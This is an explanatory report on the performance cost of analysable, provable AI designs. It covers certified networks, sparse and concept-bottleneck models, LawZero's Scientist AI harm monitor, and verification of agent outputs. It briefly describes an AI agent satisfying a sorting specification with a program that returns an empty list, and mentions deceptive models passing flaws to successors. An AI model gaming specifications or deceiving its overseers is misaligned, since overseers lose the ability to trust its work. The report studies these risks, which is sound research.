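The network's ordinary accuracy is 84% and its certified accuracy is 66%. The best unconstrained networks are about 99% accurate but come with no proofs, so for every 100 inputs the developer has given up about 15 correct answers to get 66 proofs.

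A faster approach is to design the network so that a proof comes with every answer. Each layer is built so that it cannot magnify a change, which means that moving the input by some distance moves the output by no more than that distance. (Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz.) Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with full brightness counted as 1. The answer is then safe against any change smaller than

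*safe distance = (highest score − second-highest score) / √2.*

If "dog" leads by 0.34, no change to the picture smaller than about 0.24 can overturn it. In an ordinary network, the size of the lead guarantees very little. Brau and colleagues show one in which a change of at most 0.07 to a CIFAR-10 picture erased a lead of 10.2.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with up to 2 billion parameters. The table gives their results for ImageNet and for total distance on CIFAR-10. The first two rows come from Ladner and colleagues.

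| Photographs | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | every value by up to 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | every value by up to 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | total distance of 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | total distance of 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | total distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The figures in the third row look much better than those in the first two, but they measure something different. A total distance of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by less than one step on the 255-step colour scale.

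The ImageNet scores allow one guess per picture, not the five allowed in the contest that AlexNet won. With one guess, the best unconstrained networks get about 90% right, and AlexNet got about 60% in 2012. The provable network is therefore slightly less accurate than AlexNet, even when all its correct answers are counted, whether or not they come with a proof.

### Does the price of a proof fall?

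Better methods have reduced the loss in performance, raising certified accuracy without lowering ordinary accuracy. Hu and colleagues list a 2021 network that reached 61.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a distance of 36/255, and 74.6% ordinary accuracy. Their own network, three times the size and trained without extra images, reached 71.2% certified and 81.5% ordinary accuracy.

Making networks larger has helped less. When the same team made a network 16 times larger, its certified accuracy on a 400-category version of ImageNet rose from 22.9% to 30.0% and its ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. The share of correct answers that came with a proof hardly changed, rising from 57% to 58%. On the full ImageNet, at the smaller distance, the team's 2-billion-parameter network beat a competing network with 86 million parameters by only half a percentage point of certified accuracy, though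 the smaller network had also been trained on artificial pictures.

More data and computation help, but each further gain takes much more of them. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Among networks that resist known attacks but offer no proofs, the best withstands attack on 74% of CIFAR-10 pictures after more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training. Brau and colleagues also cite an estimate that reaching about 90%, where performance is predicted to level off, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or up to a billion times as many.

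Larger networks are also harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that a wider version of the network in the 100-photograph example had higher ordinary accuracy (85.4%) but lower certified accuracy (60.3%), because the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the pictures, compared with 6.6% for the original. If all the undecided pictures could be proved, the wider network's certified accuracy would be two points higher than the original's. Part of the loss therefore reflects the limits of today's verifiers, and faster ones would recover some of it. Verifiers may also be getting easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University took second place in the 2026 contest with a verifier they had made in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

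### Which networks can be verified, and for what?

The VNN-COMP contest, held every year since 2020, is the best guide to the size of network that verifiers can attempt. In 2026 it compared 13 verifiers. The largest network they were tested on was VGG-16, an image classifier designed in 2014, with 138 million parameters, and in some of the VGG-16 problems only one pixel of the image could change. ChatGPT's network had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many, and the largest open-weight models now have a trillion or more.

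Verification is further from frontier models than parameter counts suggest. Frontier language models are transformers, which are built around attention, a step that multiplies parts of the input by one another. The contest's vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers would have a chance, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 correctly. Attention also has no fixed limit on how much it can magnify a change, so the 1-Lipschitz approach doesn't carry over directly. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those for other image networks. Hu and colleagues reached 2 billion parameters by building their network without attention.

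A certificate also guarantees very little. It shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. If a network mistakes a lorry for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every sufficiently similar picture. In one group of contest problems, the task is to check whether an indoor robot will still recognise an object if its camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Another group covers messages in which chatbot users ask whether they are talking to a machine. The proof there applies only to a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model, which nobody has verified, first turns each message into numbers.

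Proving that a network behaves safely would need a different kind of specification. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a chatbot never recommends a certain drug to a pregnant patient. Every conversation in which the patient is pregnant, including those where she only mentions a due date, would have to be described to the verifier as ranges of numbers, and nobody knows how to write such a description.

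Verifiers can prove much more useful properties when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, as in the tasks that suit analysable systems. The contest includes 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each has about 13,000 parameters and takes five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and its speed. A verifier can check, for example, that a network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The check covers the network's behaviour in every situation within the stated ranges.

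Even a small proof depends on the program that produces it. The theorems hold for exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a widely cited certification program that contained exploitable errors. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as safe, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on a large share of them. Researchers found the errors by formally verifying a certifier, as they would verify any other safety-critical software.

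### Networks with most of their connections removed

Other researchers change the training so that people can understand the network afterwards. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers that researchers at OpenAI trained to predict Python code. During training, they repeatedly set most of the weights (the parameters that connect one part of the network to another) to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections to trace.

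They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in equally capable ordinary networks. The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies that information to the end of the text.

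The researchers understood some circuits well enough to predict failures. One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging over all the preceding text to estimate how deeply the lists are nested. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Engineers can normally make such predictions only about analysable systems.

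Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same capability, both to train and to run. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If the same ratio held at that size, training a readable model as capable as GPT-3 would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly what leading developers used for their best models in 2024 and 2025.

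Scale improves this trade-off up to a point. When the researchers made a model larger but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to read. But they could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Some of the inefficiency looks fixable, such as the many neurons that become inactive during training. The researchers attribute the rest to fundamental constraints, and they think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

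The benefits have grown since then, but the loss of performance has not obviously shrunk. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary network. Analysing a whole model would still be a huge job. Gao's team spent about a day on each of the three circuits they worked out by hand, and they chose those for their apparent simplicity. To reduce the work, they suggest training a sparse model to mirror an existing network on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

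### Networks that route their answers through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model makes only one stage of the network readable. It first scores an input for human-named concepts, such as "contract law" or "sarcasm", and then computes its output as a weighted sum of those scores. A user can see which concepts produced an answer and can strengthen or weaken any of them. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to language models. According to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), the usual drawback is that the model loses useful information the list of concepts doesn't cover.

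The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe labelling more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with about 33,000 concepts. A concept layer sits between an ordinary transformer and the final step that chooses words. It holds 4% of the model's parameters, but would hold less than 1% in a frontier model with the same concepts.

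Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer, using a range of computing budgets, to compare their performance at equal computing. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. They counted the computing used for the concept layer but not the computing used to label the text.

The evidence that the performance loss stays fixed is weaker than it sounds. In the smallest models, the concept layer made up 89% of the parameters, which made those models unusually poor and so exaggerated the improvement with size. The researchers estimate that, with unlimited computing, the prediction error of Steerling's design would approach a value between about 0.14 and 2.47. That range is too wide to show whether using concepts reduces performance in the long run. Steerling's actual error was 2.72, compared with a forecast of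 2.61. Settling the matter would require training the same 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer, but Guide Labs compared Steerling with other companies' models instead.

Steerling's results against similar models are mixed. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size averaged from 48.2% to 67.3%. The others used 2 to 16 times as much computing, so concepts don't explain all of the gap. Guide Labs also made mistakes in training, such as hiding too much of the text and including too little mathematics and code, and only partly repaired the damage later. After further training to follow instructions, the gap widened: Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, while the mean for five comparable models was about 45%. All of these models are far below the frontier. Steerling solved 49% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that frontier models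 get almost entirely right.

Making Steerling readable reduces its performance little, partly because much of the model remains unreadable. The concept layer breaks each word's score into exact contributions, but the transformer underneath decides which concepts are present, and nobody can read how it does so. Before instruction training, the concept layer supplied about 88% of the contributions by size, including those from concepts that the model learned during training and no person had named. The rest came through an unlabelled channel, which the researchers kept because removing it reduced the model's capability too much.

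Turning concepts up or down has also been of limited use so far. In an early test, raising a concept inside the model made it appear more strongly in the text than asking for it in the prompt did, but the writing was much worse. With extra training, the combined score for concept and quality rose to 1.15 out of 2, about the same as prompting had achieved on the earlier version. A developer worried about the pregnant patient could check whether a concept such as "pregnancy" was active when Steerling named a drug, and could suppress the drug's name. But the developer would still have to run the model to find out whether it had detected that the patient was pregnant.

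## Is the gap inherent, or a result of where the money and effort went?

Trained networks may be ahead on tasks involving photographs and language because no system built from understood parts can do those tasks well, or because researchers and chip designers have put far more money and effort into networks. If the gap comes from that investment, moving funding to the alternatives might close it, but if the gap is inherent, a government that funded them would be wasting its money.

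### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding what works), gave the classic argument for an inherent gap in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and it can even hinder further progress.

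Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation.

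These examples are evidence against writing knowledge by hand, but not always against analysable systems. Sutton names search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation, and engineers understand search very well. IBM's Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, contained no neural network, and its designers had built in thousands of features for judging positions. Hidden Markov models learn from data, but their designers can give each part a meaning, such as a stage in pronouncing a vowel. An analysable system that learns could therefore benefit from cheaper computing too.

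Sutton's other conclusion is a bigger problem for critics of deep learning. He thinks the contents of minds are so complex that people should build only methods for discovering them. If he is right about the complexity, any system that can understand a doctor's letter may contain more than a person could ever check, whatever method produced it.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. Most of its components existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were too slow to train networks with many layers because they spent so much time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics processors, designed for video games, turned out to be good at multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation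 in a network. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two ordinary processors and four graphics processors.

Both explanations predict that the gap will widen for now, Sutton's because computing is getting cheaper and Hooker's because chipmakers increasingly design for networks. A widening gap therefore doesn't favor either explanation. They differ over what would happen if another approach got suitable chips and years of funding. It could catch up on Hooker's account, but on Sutton's it could do so only if it can turn extra computation into better performance.

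### Analysable systems once had the advantage

Something like this experiment has already taken place. Hooker points out that most mainstream AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s used symbolic methods, which combine a store of knowledge with logical rules. The main programming languages suited those methods, as did several special-purpose computers of the 1980s. Japan spent about $400 million on a symbolic AI project, the Fifth Generation programme, which ended in 1992 without producing the general reasoning machines it had promised. In the United States, the Cyc project spent well over 1,000 person-years writing down common-sense knowledge as logical statements. It found some commercial uses but never came close to understanding ordinary text as language models do.

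Deep learning overtook its rivals in image recognition before it had much funding. Three researchers at the University of Toronto used graphics cards made for gamers to build AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Most of the investment came after that win. Unequal funding therefore can't explain the gap in 2012, although the games industry had paid to develop the chips.

The older failures do not settle the question either, because computers in the 1980s were also too slow for neural networks to do well. Nobody has spent anything like a modern budget on analysable systems that learn. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

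Her best recent example is the capsule network, a design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about chips that favour transformers over text diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it into text. But capsule networks and diffusion models are both trained networks, so if better chips made them competitive, developers would have a new kind of network that was just as hard to analyse.

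Two cases are more relevant to assurance. Hooker noted in 2020 that chips could not run a network faster when scattered individual weights were set to zero. Gao and colleagues later made their readable transformers this way, and chips designed for such networks might recover some of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold loss of efficiency. Probabilistic programs have a similar problem, because they may follow a different branch of code for each hypothesis, while graphics processors work fastest when they do the same thing to many numbers at once. However, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, by the estimates Hooker cites. Chipmakers also need a use that will last more than three years, so an approach with no customers has trouble getting a chip made.

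### What the alternatives have had to spend

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. No alternative to deep learning has had a budget anywhere near this large.

LawZero, a non-profit that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is probably the best funded. It began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million. Even the full amount would be about 4% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, according to Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio’s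 LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

Conjecture, a London company, had raised about $10 million by mid-2023, according to critics of its work. That year its founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, proposed "cognitive emulation", building systems that reason in steps like a person's and have known limits on what they can do. A cognitive emulation of a doctor might list the symptoms, look up possible causes and rule them out one at a time, and a human doctor could check each step. Language models could do some of the steps, as long as each model did a small job that people could check. The proposal contained no measurements, so it doesn't show how much performance developers would lose by building systems this way.

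Russell's work on probabilistic programming is the furthest from deep learning. Schmidt Sciences describes his project with Berkeley colleagues Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung as based on the hypothesis that general-purpose AI has to know things and reason with what it knows. Its funding comes from a fellowship programme that divides $125 million over five years among many researchers in many fields. The British agency ARIA also set aside £59 million for AI with mathematical guarantees, though it has since changed its plans.

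These figures show that nobody has tested the alternatives at scale, so whether they would work is still unknown. Investors may have avoided them because they looked unpromising. A fairer test would train small versions of both kinds of system on the same data, with several computing budgets, to see which improves faster as computing increases. If the alternatives started behind but improved faster, they could be worth funding, while if they soon levelled off, that would fit Sutton's prediction. Such a test would cost far less than training a frontier model.

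### Scientist AI

LawZero plans such a comparison for its own design, Scientist AI. Bengio argues that ordinary training gives models goals nobody chose, because they first learn to imitate people and then to produce answers people reward. Scientist AI should instead estimate what is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages.

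First, software labels the training data. If someone on a forum writes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the software records that this person made the claim on a certain date. "The drug is safe in pregnancy" becomes a separate statement, and the system has to estimate how probable it is. The software records only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts.

A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any such statement, given everything in the data. A second component can suggest intermediate statements, such as "the drug crosses the placenta", which the Predictor also assesses. The Predictor is rewarded in training only for explaining a fixed set of data. It is not rewarded for anything that happens after it answers, including its predictions coming true.

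Finally, ordinary code checks each answer before release. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. The code compares the two using log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of harm. If releasing an answer would raise the probability from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The code withholds the answer if the rise reaches a chosen limit.

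The main theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even with this check in place:

*probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R*

Bengio and colleagues define *R* by sorting randomly initialised Predictors into groups with similar training scores and taking the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

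But the mistakes might not be independent. A Predictor with one general blind spot about manipulation could make all 10,000, so *R* could be much larger than Bengio and colleagues' figure suggests. They call the figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. They also say that neither *R* nor *C* can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove it. The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the Predictor.

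The July 2026 paper therefore offers a design and a conditional proof, but no trained system. It specifies what the labelling software must do but provides no finished algorithm, and it leaves experiments to future work. In late November, LawZero's *Research* page listed an experiment on whether existing language models notice changes to their internal signals, but no trained Scientist AI. The page also omitted the July paper, so its list was incomplete. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing to train and evaluate parts of the system.

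Bengio responded to the objection that Scientist AI can't compete in an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He mainly argued that it keeps most of what makes current models powerful, including transformers, the usual training method and nearly all the data. He thinks it need not cost more to train, and might even be more capable, because a model that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in a method that gave them better models. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies are too busy competing to try a different method.

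Bengio also proposes starting small. LawZero could sell Scientist AI as a monitor for other companies' agents before building its own agent. It could also retrain existing open-weight models to behave more like Scientist AI, which would be quick but would lose the mathematical guarantees. Training a frontier-scale version from scratch would cost billions of dollars. When Wiblin asked whether Scientist AI might come too late, Bengio said that even a 1% chance of everyone dying makes it irrational not to try. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that the system would be competitive.

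LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. But customers increasingly pay for agents that complete tasks, and developers improve those agents by rewarding successful outcomes. The Predictor's training rules out rewards that would give it a preference about what happens in the world. Bengio says he can build a capable agent by asking the Predictor which actions would achieve a goal safely. The most important open question about the design's performance is whether such an agent could match agents trained directly on results.

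Scientist AI's success would help the case for assurance if LawZero could replace the theorem's assumptions with evidence. But Scientist AI is still a trained network, so its success would not support abandoning deep learning.

### How Russell's 2023 forecast turned out

In his Senate testimony, Russell said that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to lead to general-purpose AI. He thought three breakthroughs were still needed: a consistent internal model of the world, a way to accumulate knowledge and make discoveries, and a way to plan over long periods. He said the core ideas for each already existed, but mostly outside deep learning. He also warned against complacency, because many groups were working on the weaknesses he described.

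One of those weaknesses was arithmetic. In 2023, language models could not reliably add long numbers, despite training on millions of examples. Frontier models now do well even on research-level mathematics, and can write and run a short program to get an exact sum.

Russell had a good explanation for why networks had difficulty with complex plans. A network passes its input through a fixed number of layers before producing each word, so it could not do more computation for a harder problem. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, get round this by writing out their working and reading it back. A network with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words of working has, in effect, used a million layers in sequence before it answers.

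METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which these models succeed half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models have clearly become much better at long tasks, but a 50% success rate is far too low for assurance, and the horizon for reliable success is shorter.

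Progress on memory is less complete. Russell noted that in 2023 a model remembered only the text in its current input. Developers now add software that preserves a model's notes or reasoning, which has improved scores on NetHack and ARC-AGI-3. But some of the models that Singh and colleagues tested got worse at NetHack as they revised their notes, so keeping notes does not guarantee learning.

Reasoning models are evidence both for and against Russell's forecast. They are trained with reinforcement learning, a method much older than modern deep learning, which Russell, in his testimony, traced to a draughts program shown on television in 1956. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, let it try each one many times, and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this raised one model's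 score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The improvement came from a change in training, not just from more text and larger networks, so Russell was right that scaling up next-word prediction would not be enough by itself.

But developers added the missing idea to deep learning within about two years, and the resulting models are still trained networks that nobody can fully explain. Developers then improved these models by using more computing power for the new kind of training, as Sutton would have predicted. The part that can be analysed is the program that checks the answers, and the finished model can work without it. Russell's forecast was fairly accurate about what language models lacked, but it gave little reason to expect systems built on other principles to benefit. The competitiveness objection is therefore stronger than it was in 2023.

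### AI that speeds up AI research

METR also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, which make up much of AI research. This could increase the lead of whichever design is ahead. Suppose networks are two years of research ahead of an alternative, and AI then triples the speed of research on networks alone. Two years later, network researchers will have made six years of progress and the others two, so the lead will have grown to six years.

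If researchers on the alternative can use the same models and also work three times as fast, the lead stays at two years' worth of research at the old pace, which they could now cover in eight months. Access to models therefore matters a lot, and so does computing power, since researchers still have to run experiments. The leading companies have more of both, including models they haven't released. But as Huang and Xiao's game-playing programs suggest, coding agents may be especially useful for analysable systems, which have always needed a lot of skilled labour.

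LawZero may be reluctant to take full advantage of this. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio asked companies not to use untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI, because a deceptive model could pass its flaws on to its successor. A laboratory that follows his advice must do more of its research by hand while competitors automate theirs.

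## Can trained networks be used to build assured systems?

A developer who needs assurance may not have to give up deep learning. A trained network could do the difficult creative work, such as writing a program or planning a sequence of actions, while simpler software checks the result against a written requirement and rejects anything that fails. The developer would have to trust the requirement and the checking software, but not the network. If this works, it is the best technical answer to the competitiveness objection, because developers could meet a high safety standard and keep most of the abilities they chose networks for.

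### Why an untrusted network can supply a trustworthy proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explain that trained networks might be used to build assured systems because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A proof written out in full is a string of symbols in which each line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, so finding the right one can take years. To check a proof, a program only has to go through the lines in order. One checker has just 300 lines of Python, so an expert can read all of it. Its result doesn't depend on where the proof came from, so a valid proof from a deceptive AI system is as good as one from a mathematician.

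Trained networks are good at large searches, such as those in Go and chess. They can also make a search smaller by splitting a proof into steps. If a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search may have to try about a trillion combinations. If a network splits the proof into two halves of 20 choices that can be searched separately, the search may have to try only about two million.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect developers to leave the network out of most finished products. They think networks beat other software because networks are good at learning. Once a network has found a good method, they expect ordinary code to carry it out just as well. A language model could write that code directly, as coding agents did for Huang and Xiao's game-playing programs. Or a second AI system could examine a trained network and extract its method. Extraction is much further off, given how slowly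 Gao's team worked out simple circuits even in small networks designed to be readable. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that only human-level AI may be able to turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think waiting until then would be too late for safety.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues would allow the network to stay in the finished product, provided that a verifier approves its outputs before they take effect. They call this family of designs Guaranteed Safe AI. Suppose a network controls the inlet valve of a chemical tank:

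1. Engineers write a world model, a mathematical description of how the tank responds. When the valve is open, the level rises by 2 to 3 centimetres a minute.
2. They write a specification, which is that the level must never exceed 200 centimetres.
3. The level is now 180 centimetres, and the network proposes opening the valve for six minutes. The verifier calculates that the level will reach 198 centimetres at most, which proves that the plan meets the specification.
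4. A gatekeeper, a checked component between the network and the valve, lets the plan take effect.

If the network had proposed eight minutes, the level could have ended up anywhere from 196 to 204 centimetres. The gatekeeper would have blocked the plan, even though it might have been harmless.

The verifier checks the plan rather than the network, so the plant's owner could install a better network and keep the same world model, specification and verifier. This helps with training competitiveness, because a developer would not have to fall behind its rivals while assuring each new network from scratch. Nor would anyone have to understand the network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and they think a world model may likewise be easier to understand than the system that acts in it.

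They grade each of the three parts on its own scale, because a project may be strong in one and weak in another.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
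| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to state | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | No numerical guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give what Dalrymple and colleagues consider strong guarantees.

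Even a perfect proof depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that a plan is safe for *n* steps, then

*probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.*

With an ε of 0.1%, the guarantee is 99% for ten steps but 37% for 1,000. To meet Russell's figure of one in 100 million over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100 billion, which nobody could establish just by observing a tank. One remedy is to approve the system for a short period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to a simpler controller.

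### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Specifications are also easy to get wrong. Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specifies that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. The agent supplies a program that always returns an empty list, along with a valid proof that the program meets the specification. The proof checker correctly accepts it, because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

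The company then adds that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. If this only means that every number in either list must appear in the other, the program may still turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3, so the company has to require that each number appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Even then, the program could take a year to finish unless the specification also limits its running time.

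*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three questions about a verified program: whether the verifier accepts the proof, whether the proof is about the specification the customer supplied, and whether that specification matches what the customer meant. The empty-list program fails only on the third, which is the hardest for software to check.

The same thing can happen to experts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe using AI agents to verify xv6, MIT's small teaching operating system. One theorem was meant to show that the file system survives a power cut. But it assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of its original disk, so it proved nothing about files saved before the cut. An agent had noted this in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full. They found out only when they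 asked whether every part of the project was finished, and later proved a theorem that does cover saved files.

AI can help write specifications, but it does not yet do so reliably. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), 169 of 188 AI-written specifications for short programming problems were correct or defensible. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on real software issues. They resolved 85% on their own and between 94% and 96% with a correct formal specification, depending on the verification tool. Having the agents write their own specifications did not help. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of writing specifications, with AI assistance, and these results suggest that this will be much of the work left to people.

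### What verified software costs

Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and devices). It has only about 8,700 lines of C, but Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that it took about two person-years to design and write, and about 20 to verify, including building tools. Researchers later extended the proofs to show that seL4 enforces access control and protects confidential data, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026).

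The US defence research agency DARPA tested whether such software withstands attack. In its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, engineers installed seL4 and other verified components in real vehicles, including a helicopter. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, reports that they held up against sustained attempts to break in. In one test, attackers who already controlled the helicopter's camera software could not reach the flight controls. DARPA showed that verification works outside the laboratory, but verifying most software was still too expensive.

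AI has since greatly reduced the labour. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose verifier fills in much of the reasoning automatically, but on only 27% of those in Lean, where the author usually has to supply more of the proof. The problems in the two languages were not all the same. On a Dafny test that required only proofs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

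Progress continued in 2026. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026) reported that a coding agent proved all 318 theorems in a set of which earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the harder task of writing and verifying whole software projects to given specifications. The best agent completed 27 of 43 projects, and all the agents failed on ten of the other 16. The agents had most trouble with properties that involve many parts of a project. Developers have released stronger models since then.

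Benchmarks can make verification look easier than it is by supplying half-finished proofs. *SeVerus* (2026) took verified projects and gradually removed the supporting material that people had written for the proofs. With less of this material, AI agents succeeded less often and cost more.

The xv6 project is better evidence because the researchers started from nothing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich took 102 days to verify 6,657 lines of code, including building their framework. Agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of definitions, specifications and proofs. If both researchers worked on nothing else, the project took about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The two projects aren't equivalent, since the xv6 theorems don't show that the system keeps data confidential or that it will ever finish a task, but they do cover the compiled machine code and the processor's behaviour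 in great detail. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, which students have studied for years.

Agents may also reduce the work of maintaining verified software. Every change to xv6 altered the machine code that the proofs were about, and agents repaired the proofs within several hours each time. But they needed expert direction. The researchers' prompts were about three times as long as their paper, and some agents spent days producing lemmas without getting closer to a proof. The agents were particularly bad at finding the right abstractions, such as reasoning about files and directories instead of individual blocks on a disk.

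*SafeJIT* (2026) describes how one researcher directed agents running Claude Opus 5.5 as they wrote and verified a just-in-time compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code as they run. The work took four weeks.

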